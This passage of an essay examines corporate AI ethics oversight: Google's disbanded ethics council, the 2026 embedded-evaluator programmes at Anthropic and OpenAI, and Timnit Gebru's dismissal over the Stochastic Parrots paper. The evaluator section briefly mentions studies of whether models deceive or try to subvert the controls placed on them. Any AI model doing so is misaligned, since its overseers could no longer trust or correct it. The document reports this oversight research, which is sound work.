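Google shut the council down five days after Gershgorn welcomed companies "ceding a little power". Google seems to have ceded little, if any, power, since it chose the members, could disregard their advice, and ended the council by editing a blog post. It gave up only some control over its reputation, because a member could leave publicly, as Acquisti did.

After the council collapsed, Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute called for public accountability and "real oversight authority". Richardson wanted companies to publish the responsibilities of their ethics boards, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a board was "a moral compass or just another rubber stamp". Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its own work on Project Maven, was similarly wary of boards whose suggestions a company had no legal obligation to follow. Gershgorn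 had less information because he wrote before the collapse, but he could have asked what the council was allowed to do, since Google had already announced it.

The council's membership also mattered. Richardson also wanted companies to disclose how they select members. Sam Gregory, programme director at the human rights group Witness, told MIT Technology Review that a council needs the authority to say no to projects, and that nobody with a discriminatory record should sit on it. Membership matters more when a council has that authority. If Google had given its council a vote on facial recognition products, James's views on transgender people would have been a much more serious problem, and Gibbens might have had to vote on technology that affected Trumbull's business.

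Still, the council's lack of authority seems the deeper problem. Eight ideal members working under the same terms would have given better advice, but Google could still have ignored it. Giving the council a veto would have caused problems too. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University called ethics boards "nobody's day job", and part-time advisers who meet four times a year would know too little about most products to use a veto well.

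### The evaluators of 2026

In 2026 two AI companies tried outside scrutiny by people whose regular job it is. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them.

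Google never promised its council anything like this, and METR soon used the right to disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI could speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR read a private version of Anthropic's report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

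Anthropic can still withhold a great deal, because it may require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information and it decides what belongs in them. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers can't check much of its reasoning. The conflict may be hard to avoid, because a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that the details that show how dangerous a model is can also be trade secrets.

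OpenAI announced a more restricted arrangement on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined task. Transluce has six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research described a longer project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them.

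Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is stricter for conversations with staff. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

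Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics told NPR that the company had fallen well short. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that assessors could ask to speak to staff who were not on the approved list. It also said it expected the relationships to deepen.

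By Richardson's tests, these evaluators clearly improve on the council in public accountability, and improve on it less in authority. They can examine systems before release and publish unwelcome conclusions, but accounts of the two programmes mention no right to stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, as Google chose its council. The evaluators have a narrower task, which is to assess whether a model is dangerous and whether the company's safeguards would catch it. Their findings would not settle whether Google should sell facial recognition to a police force, which is closer to the kind of question the council was for.

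Some of these limits could change if governments took part. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments might support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

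## In-house ethics research: the departure of Timnit Gebru

In-house ethics researchers study the harms of AI while working for a company that builds it. Google's internal reviewers could hold back a product, at least in principle, but its ethics researchers could only publish findings and try to persuade product teams. Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google in late 2020 was over a paper on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

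No OneZero article by Gershgorn on the dispute is known. Other journalists established the facts. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed emails from both sides. Karen Hao interviewed Gebru for MIT Technology Review (2020), and Simonite (2021) reconstructed the events for WIRED in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*.

### What the team could change

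Margaret Mitchell formed the Ethical AI team in late 2017, and Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. The team grew to about a dozen people, including social scientists. Google held it up as "a shining example" of how to deal with the problems the company's inventions raised, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*.

The team changed some products. Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, tended to assume that an engineer was a "he". A team member spoke quietly to an engineer on the project, and Google eventually removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. The team also invented Model Cards, which describe the conditions in which an algorithm works well or badly, and Google's cloud division began publishing them. It also helped persuade Google to limit its facial recognition service to public figures and sell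 it only to vetted media companies. Microsoft and Amazon were selling much broader services at the time, so these limits probably cost Google some business.

All of this depended on goodwill. Mitchell sometimes wrote code for product teams herself because Google didn't regularly assign engineers to such work. In September 2020, Simonite reports, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's team.

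### Publication review

Google's researchers had more freedom to publish than to change products, but the company checked their papers before publication. It had good reason to, since a paper can reveal trade secrets or private data. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, said reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review", according to Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*.

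Papers on ethics seem to have been harder to publish. Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning was held up for months while managers debated whether the company should discuss discrimination by software at all. Even Mitchell's first Google paper, on detecting smiles equally well across races and genders, required rounds of meetings with lawyers. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that public relations and policy staff had "watered down the research results a lot" in earlier work.

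This matters most when a paper criticises something the employer sells. Reviewers who work for the company have a reason to prefer milder wording, even if they are honest, and readers can't see what they removed. One Google employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Large language models were very close to search, since Google was already using its own model, BERT, to interpret search queries. Google researchers had also pioneered the type of neural network behind these models in 2017, as Fortune (2020) pointed out.

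### The paper

In September 2020, Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of these models. Bender hadn't, and the two decided to write a paper with Mitchell, three more members of the Google team and one of Bender's students.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used earlier studies, rather than new experiments, to argue that the field was building ever larger language models without enough thought about the risks. One risk was the expense of training, which could occupy thousands of powerful processors and use a great deal of electricity. Another was the data. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words and OpenAI's GPT-3 on almost half a trillion, mostly taken from the web. No one can check that much text, so developers couldn't say how much racist or sexist language a model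 had absorbed and might repeat.

The title gives a third argument. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the paper treated a language model as a statistical mimic that, like a parrot, repeats language without knowing what it implies. The danger is greater when the output is fluent, because people may assume it has a considered meaning.

Bender and colleagues recommended weighing the environmental and financial costs first, and choosing and documenting data carefully instead of "ingesting everything on the web". They also wanted more research into alternatives to ever larger models, which was awkward for Google because its researchers were building a bigger successor to BERT. Still, an academic who read the submitted version of the paper called it "middle of the road", and Mitchell expected people to find it boring.

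### From the demand to the exit

Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, knew about the paper in October and told Gebru he "would definitely learn from reading it". On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice president under Dean, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

Kacholia sent a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, with instructions to read it aloud to Gebru but not give her a copy. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the list contained no requests for specific edits. It included a complaint that the paper was too bleak and a claim that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply asking how to revise the paper. The following Monday, Kacholia asked only for confirmation that Gebru had withdrawn the paper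 or removed the names from it.

Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday 1 December. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave once she had made sure her team was stable. The second went to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, the research lab that included her team. Gebru described what had happened to the paper and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because there was "zero accountability". She suggested seeking outside pressure on the company, such as from Congress.

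Kacholia rejected the offer the next day. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the second email were inconsistent with how Google expected a manager to behave.

### Resignation or firing?

Dean wrote in an email to staff that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru has always rejected this account, and later told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that she was "unequivocally fired in the middle of my vacation".

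"Firing" seems a more accurate word than "resignation" for Gebru's departure from Google. Google is right that she had raised the possibility of leaving, but she had offered to do so only if it refused her terms, and at a later date to be agreed. Google chose the date itself, cut off her account and cited her conduct as a reason for the hurry. An employer that is simply accepting a resignation has no need to do that.

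Dean and Gebru also disagreed about how much notice Google had of the paper. Dean wrote that the authors had shared it only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she started, and had heard nothing from them in two months except requests for updates. Both statements could be true, since Gebru could have told the staff about the paper without giving them a draft.

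Dean also complained that the paper ignored relevant research, including newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. He may have been right, but authors normally fix a missing citation by adding it, and the efficiency complaint concerned one of the paper's eight sections. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. If Le Roux's experience was typical, Google also held this paper to a standard it didn't usually apply.

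### The response and Mitchell's firing

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition calling the affair "unprecedented research censorship". Some computer scientists refused to review Google's conference papers, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). This was a clever protest because conferences rely on volunteer reviewers and Google contributed more papers than anyone else. The conference that accepted Gebru's paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI, turned down a $60,000 Google grant.

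Pichai promised to investigate. When the review ended in February, Dean apologised that Google had not handled the matter "with more sensitivity", but Google did not meet her team's demand to reinstate Gebru.

Mitchell, the team's other leader, had run a script to search her work email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google suspended her in January and fired her on 19 February, saying she had removed "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" (Fortune, 2021). Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell was retrieving her own notes. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she had raised concerns about race and gender equity. The firing left the Ethical AI team without either of the people who had built it, but it is weak evidence about how Google treats critical research, since Google gave a separate reason for it.

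Google had announced a reorganisation the day before, according to Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021). It put the responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, an engineering executive who had shown interest in the paper. Google also promised to double its ethics staff, which outsiders could not verify. More staff would have helped with the workload, but the dispute was over who could stop a paper, and new recruits would face the same publication review as Gebru.

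### What the case shows about research independence

Whether or not Gebru resigned, Dean's email establishes the most important fact, that Google's managers blocked a critical paper about a technology the company was selling after it had been submitted to a conference. The managers relied on internal reviewers, and Dean listed Gebru's request for the reviewers' names among the demands Google would not meet.

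Gebru's account of her exit is the basis for the claim that Google got rid of a researcher for objecting. There is good evidence that Google fired her, but the reason is less clear, because Kacholia cited her email to colleagues and not the paper. A researcher who learned of the case would probably not have found that distinction very reassuring.

Neither account proves that Google blocked the paper to protect its business. Simonite could not establish who made the decision or why. Some people at Google suspected a turf war, in which responsible AI teams with closer ties to the product groups resented Gebru's team for working on language models. Gebru, who also blamed racism and sexism, told MIT Technology Review, "I don't think the end result was just about this paper."

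Google failed to suppress the paper, which appeared in March 2021 and became far more famous than it would otherwise have been. Bender and her student didn't work for Google, so Google couldn't stop them from publishing. But the published version names only four authors, including the thinly disguised "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and omits the three other Google researchers, so Kacholia got part of what she had asked for. A paper written entirely by Google staff might never have appeared, and the public would probably not have heard about it. In April 2022 Bloomberg ran the headline "Google Paper Cites Research at Center of Its Staff Firestorm", which Bender lists among the press coverage on her page *Stochastic Parrots*.

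After the dispute, Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained that company lawyers had altered a different paper on large language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in". Dean then promised researchers firmer guidance on Google's priorities. A Google source explained that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Google had therefore responded to a dispute about research independence by giving product teams a larger role. These teams know their systems well and can catch real mistakes, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavourable finding.

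In April 2021, some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how, and that companies set up whistleblowing channels. Disclosure wouldn't stop a company from blocking a paper, but it would help readers judge how much to trust the papers it approved. Gebru wanted legal protection for people who do ethics research at companies, and more money for research outside the industry, so that researchers had a choice besides corporations and the military. She didn't conclude that companies should give up ethics research.

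The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI took on in autumn 2026 have stronger rights to publish than Gebru had, but those rights don't cover papers by the companies' own staff.
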